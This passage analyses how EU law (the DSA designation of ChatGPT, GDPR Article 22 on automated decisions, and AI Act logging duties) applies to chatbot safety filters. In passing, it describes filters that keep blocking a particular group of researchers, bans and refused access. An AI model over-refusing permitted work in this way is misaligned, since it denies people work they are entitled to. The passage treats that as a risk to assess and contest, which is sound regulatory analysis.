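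The designation adds heavier duties from January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to fundamental rights, and a filter that keeps blocking a particular group of researchers arguably belongs in that assessment. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes the designation as the first for an AI assistant and lists annual independent audits and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Approved outside researchers will also be able to request data.

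It's uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU for the search function, which is only part of the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems, which could presumably include its filters.

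The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any provider that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law allows them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human reviewer, give their side and contest the decision.

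One blocked question will rarely have effects that serious, but a permanent ban or a refused application for verified access might if the person's work depends on the model. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a trust level that in practice determines who gets access could count as an automated decision, even if a person has the final say.

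The court ruled in 2025 that people affected by such decisions are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, but not necessarily to the algorithm. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This fits the division above, in which the user learns the main criteria and the auditor sees the exact rules.

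The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules cover only high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. A general chatbot and its safety filter do not normally count as high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have other duties, such as technical documentation.

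The logging duty can still affect a filter indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, the tool is normally high-risk, so the company may need to trace a random block that interrupts a candidate's assessment. It can't do that if the model's provider doesn't report when its filter has acted. A random filter can also treat two identical applications differently, which a fixed filter would not do.

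In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so a designer should check the current text and dates of both before relying on them.
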